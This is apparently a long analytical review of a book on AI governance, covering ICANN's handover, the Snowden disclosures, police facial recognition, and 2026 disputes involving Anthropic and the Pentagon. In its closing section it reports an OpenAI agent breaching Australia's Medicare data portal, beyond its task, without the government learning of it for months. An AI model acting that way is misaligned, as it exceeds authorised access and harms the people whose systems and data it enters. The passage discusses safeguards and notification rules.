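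Mueller thought Cruz had the effect of American oversight backwards. He wrote on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front that the privileged American role was "a magnet for other governments", since it gave them a reason to demand the same power. Later events have so far supported his view. Russia and China did not take over ICANN. ICANN also refused Ukraine's request to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of 2022, and Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* cites this refusal as evidence of ICANN's neutrality. But the United States kept some influence. ICANN is still a California corporation, in line with the 1998 policy's call for a headquarters in the United States, and in 2020 it blocked the sale of the .org registry after California's attorney general urged it to.

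Strickling claimed that governments had also become more supportive of the multistakeholder model. He contrasted the 89 that had backed a larger ITU role at Dubai with the roughly 30 that approved the transition plan at an ICANN meeting in March 2016. The comparison is weak because the two groups were deciding different questions, and 30 is fewer than the 55 countries that had declined to sign at Dubai.

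### How much did Snowden change?

The challenge at Dubai came before the disclosures, so they cannot have caused it. In Mueller's account, they did not start the American change of policy either. He told Hendrix that other governments at Dubai were "beating the US over the head" because it called for governance without state control while keeping a special position for itself. American officials became convinced that the best answer was to do what they had promised in 1998, and the disclosures then added to the pressure.

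Mueller's sequence is plausible, but it depends on what officials were thinking before the announcement. NTIA's explanation in 2014 was that ICANN had matured. An administration embarrassed by a spying scandal would have had good reason to give that explanation whether or not ICANN's maturity was the main cause.

The better evidence for Snowden's influence is the change in who was calling for an end to the American role. Before June 2013 the loudest demands came from governments that wanted more state control. By early 2014 ICANN's leaders and the European Commission had joined them. That February the Commission called for a clear timetable, citing the loss of confidence that surveillance had caused. Washington could not dismiss the Commission's demand as a cover for censorship, as it could Russia's. The disclosures probably brought the handover forward and made it harder to postpone again.

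The disclosures did not lead to a repeat of the 2012 failure in Dubai. At its next major conference, in October and November 2014, the ITU voted only to elect officers. A participant writing for the Technology Liberation Front gave much of the credit to the Dubai failure, when other countries had thought the Americans were bluffing about refusing to sign. The March 2014 announcement may also have helped by removing the grievance that had united Washington's critics. In this dispute, the disclosures seem to have helped people who wanted ICANN free of every government more than they helped states that wanted control themselves.

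Mueller supports Harding's claims that the United States went back on its promise, that the disclosures made other countries doubt it was a neutral steward, and that the resulting pressure mattered. He says that American control of ICANN had no connection with the surveillance programmes, but that critics were not entirely unfair to link the two politically. He also thinks the disclosures revived the idea of technological sovereignty, under which each nation seeks more power over its own part of the internet. Brazil, for instance, considered forcing companies to store Brazilians' data inside the country, but dropped the proposal in 2014.

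Harding and Mueller differ most over when the United States turned away from the open internet. Harding dates the change to 9/11, while Mueller dates it to about 2018, when the first Trump administration began treating Chinese apps and equipment as threats to national security. Biden continued that policy. By 2018, the US government had given up its oversight of ICANN.

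## What should AI developers and governments learn from this history?

Harding advises democratic governments not to make surveillance the main use of AI. During the ICANN dispute, the United States wanted other countries to trust it to manage the internet while its agencies were using the internet to spy on them. She expects that if democracies repeat this with AI, authoritarian rivals will copy them and allies will distrust them. She writes that "leading AI democracies" must ask how "the examples we set" will shape the world (p. 180).

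Harding's argument holds up better for allies than for rivals. Germany and Brazil turned against the US government after 2013. But China was building its national camera network in the 2000s, well before any British police force tried facial recognition on a crowd, and it needed no Western example. A democracy that adopts similar surveillance mainly loses its standing to object. That matters in countries still deciding which surveillance technology to buy and from whom.

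Governments also have a domestic reason for restraint. Jonathon Penney, who found the fall in Wikipedia views after June 2013, and the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in The Guardian that widespread AI surveillance could corrode democracy and social progress, according to Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026).

### What she asks of developers

Harding thinks developers should decide what a system is for and whom it serves, and accept limits on it. She also wants them to be more humble. Drawing on her own years in the industry, she says compromise and "acceptance that your world view might not be correct" are rare there (p. 120). In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, she says she is happy for AI to recommend a television show but would be much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer, so she thinks people should be careful about where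 they use it.

DeepMind, Harding's former employer, had a clear and worthwhile purpose when it set out to build an app to detect kidney injury, but it did not ask the patients whose data it used. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving it the records of about 1.6 million patients for the project. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not properly told the patients. DeepMind admitted that it had designed the tool for doctors and nurses and had given too little thought to its accountability to patients.

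Harding wants governments and companies to share decisions with people outside the field. She says little about who should decide when those people disagree. Still, Chesterman finds the book most compelling where Harding argues that innovators and disruptors cannot be left to decide the future alone.

The paperback of Harding's book came out in September 2025 with a new preface. The publisher still summarizes her position as that AI should be peaceful in intent, accept limitations, put purpose before profit and rest on public trust.

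### Live facial recognition

Harding gives live facial recognition as an example of a use of AI that a democracy might limit. The software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. Police park a van in a busy street and load a list of wanted people. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to every face on the list. If a score is above a threshold, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.

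The cameras scan everyone to find a few, which is what people disliked about bulk collection. An important difference is that British police almost immediately delete the data of people who don't match, whereas the NSA kept its phone records for five years.

In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests after facial recognition alerts, according to its own annual report. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. That error rate is very low, but the racial pattern could badly damage trust. The government has been expanding use of the technology, supplying ten vans to seven forces in 2025 and announcing plans for 50 in January 2026.

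The law has lagged behind police use of live facial recognition. Police rely on general common-law powers, together with data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The College of Policing responded with national guidance. Parliament had still not passed a law specifically about facial recognition when the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

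The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, has made it harder to present this as a cautious programme. openDemocracy's *The AI Panopticon* quotes her "ultimate vision" of using AI to achieve what Jeremy Bentham attempted with his panopticon, a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. She was describing her ambitions for the justice system in her previous job, not for shoppers in Croydon, but the comparison is still very unlikely to reassure them.

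Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder and rape, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

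Even then, a member state must first pass a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases, approval can come up to 24 hours afterwards. A typical London deployment, with thousands of people on the watchlist for offences of varying seriousness, would not qualify. The Act has looser rules for searching recorded footage later, so the ban covers less of the police's use of facial recognition than it might appear to.

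### Why a limit might help

Harding thinks limits of this kind can help a technology spread, because people accept it more readily once they know how far it will go. She cites as a precedent the 14-day rule, which forbids scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than two weeks after fertilisation.

A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984. At about 15 days an embryo develops the "primitive streak", the first sign of a body's layout, and after that it can no longer split into twins. This gave the number some biological basis, but Warnock mainly wanted a line that everyone could understand and nobody could argue their way around. Opponents wanted to ban embryo research entirely, and in 1985 a bill to do so won a large majority in an early Commons vote. Parliament instead passed a law in 1990 that gave scientists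 a secure legal basis for research within the limit, under licence from a new regulator, and made it a crime to go past it.

The comparison between embryo research and policing has two weaknesses. The 14-day rule barely restricted researchers in 1990, because no one could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. Scientists came close only in 2016, and some have since pressed for a 28-day limit. A police force that accepted the European limits would give up arrests it is already making. Chesterman also notes that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, which makes it easier to agree on what should be off limits. Police can use the same facial recognition equipment to find a murderer or a protester, and an onlooker can't tell which they are looking for.

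Limits on AI, like limits on surveillance, are more useful when outsiders can check them. The public can't verify a police force's assurance that it uses a surveillance tool proportionately. But a law could list the crimes for which police may use the tool, require a judge's approval, and require forces to publish their errors. Anyone could then see whether the police had followed the law.

### ICANN and the critics

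Harding hopes for an international institution like ICANN, independent of any one government, to look after such limits. Ruth Aylett, reviewing the book in the Morning Star, thinks this is where Harding's history helps least. ICANN regulates internet addresses, not what people do with the internet, which Aylett calls "a much bigger can of worms". Chesterman makes a similar objection about ICANN's narrow remit.

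They are right, and weak incentives to comply are a deeper problem than the size of the task. A network operator that ignored ICANN's root list would cut itself off from the rest of the internet, but an AI company can ignore an international standard without any comparable loss and may even gain customers.

The best reply is that Harding can borrow ICANN's way of working without its remit. As Chesterman himself observes, bodies like the United Nations are ill-suited to involving companies directly and often resist it, yet companies now build nearly all the leading AI models. Multistakeholder governance like ICANN's at least gives those companies a recognised role. A similar body might handle narrow technical jobs, such as setting a common format for reporting AI accidents, but it could not decide whether police should scan crowds, which is a matter for legislatures.

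One of Chesterman's broader objections is that the internet's openness also helped surveillance tools to spread. Harding can reply that an open network did not force companies to store so much readable data, or governments to collect it in bulk. Anyone can connect to the internet and send an encrypted message that the network's operators cannot read. Openness made mass surveillance possible, but people still chose to carry it out, and Harding wants to change those choices.

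Chesterman also thinks the "you" of Harding's title mostly means people in Western democracies. He was principal researcher for a United Nations advisory body that looked at prominent international efforts to govern AI, and he reports that the G7 countries had joined all of them while more than a hundred other states had joined none. Harding could answer that voters can most easily restrain their own governments, and that Western governments did much of the damage she describes. That is a fair defence of her advice on surveillance, but a much weaker defence of her hopes for an international body, since governments excluded from writing the rules have little reason to respect them.

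The book's reliance on exceptional leaders is more awkward, because Harding wants ordinary people to take charge. Her space chapter depends on Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, her IVF chapter on Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, and much of her account of the early internet on Al Gore. She also believes that the political will to lead is now missing (p. 38). If technology needs great leaders and there are none, it isn't obvious what a reader should do. Her best answer is her account of the hundreds of little-known people who spent two years on mailing lists working out how ICANN could leave American oversight, which no president could have done for them.

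Aylett complains that the labour movement gets "zero mentions" in the book, although AI surveillance affects working conditions and the right to dissent. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of unions, has drafted its own bill on AI in employment. Leaving out unions is a serious omission because they, unlike scattered citizens, can withhold something the other side needs. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike and won a contract that stops studios from forcing them to use AI. Chesterman's review also covers *Power and Progress*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that early industrial workers got a share of the gains from new machines by organising. Harding's case for public involvement doesn't exclude unions, but it would be stronger if it included them.

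### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Two disputes in 2026 raise some difficulties for her advice. Harding wrote the book before either of them, so the comparisons that follow are this report's extension of her argument.

Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Defense Department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also thought Claude was too unreliable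 for autonomous killing.

On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California saw the two threats as contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to national security. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

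The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and set aside one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority read that law as covering any supplier that might alter a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges said the department could not use systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also held that the department had acted because of the contract term, not the company's opinions.

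Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Anthropic petitioned the appeals court again on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case.

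Anthropic appears to have done what Harding asks of developers. It said what its system should not be used for, admitted that the system might fail, and kept to its limits despite serious consequences. The history of surveillance also gives some reason to be wary of allowing "all lawful uses". The NSA's phone records programme relied on a reading of section 215 that the government's own watchdog later rejected, and agencies can still buy personal data from brokers without a court order. Pentagon officials replied that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, according to The Next Web (2026). Thirty-seven researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the company's lawsuit.

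But Anthropic, not voters, chose these limits, and another company could drop them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Is a Test of Control* (2026) describes the conflict as being over where control of AI should rest, and argues that neither side had it quite right. Harding wants the public to share in such decisions, but here a company and a government department were negotiating by private email. Congress could have settled the surveillance question by passing a law.

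Anthropic also could not enforce the limits technically or see directly how the department used Claude. And the limits protected only Americans. The terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence, so they made the same distinction between Americans and foreigners as section 702. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have done little for trust between states, which Harding cares about most.

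The dispute offers mixed evidence on whether limits help adoption. After the break, Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, while OpenAI met a backlash for taking over the Pentagon business, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*. Some of that was surely due to publicity, and downloads are weak evidence of lasting trust. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had also stated red lines almost identical to Anthropic's, so the customers who switched may have been responding more to Anthropic's public refusal than to any difference in the rules. Anthropic lost most of its market among government buyers because of its limits.

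### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September.

OpenAI's case resembles the Snowden affair mainly in the late discovery, since it did not involve state surveillance. Merkel and Rousseff were angry about the spying and about having to learn of it from newspapers. A government that hears about a breach three months late will reasonably wonder what else it hasn't heard about, even if the breach did little harm. How much of the delay OpenAI could have avoided depends on when its staff noticed the breach.

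Harding's advice to decide what a system is for isn't enough for AI agents. The 14-day rule works because it binds scientists, who can understand a law and fear the penalty for breaking it. An AI agent may go beyond its task whatever its developer intended, so the developer also needs technical barriers and a way to notice when those barriers fail.

Governments could set a deadline for companies to tell the victim when their AI agents break into someone else's systems. Data breach laws generally place that duty on the organisation that held the data, on the reasonable assumption that intruders won't report themselves. But when the intruder is a company's own AI agent, the company may be the first to know and can notify the victim.
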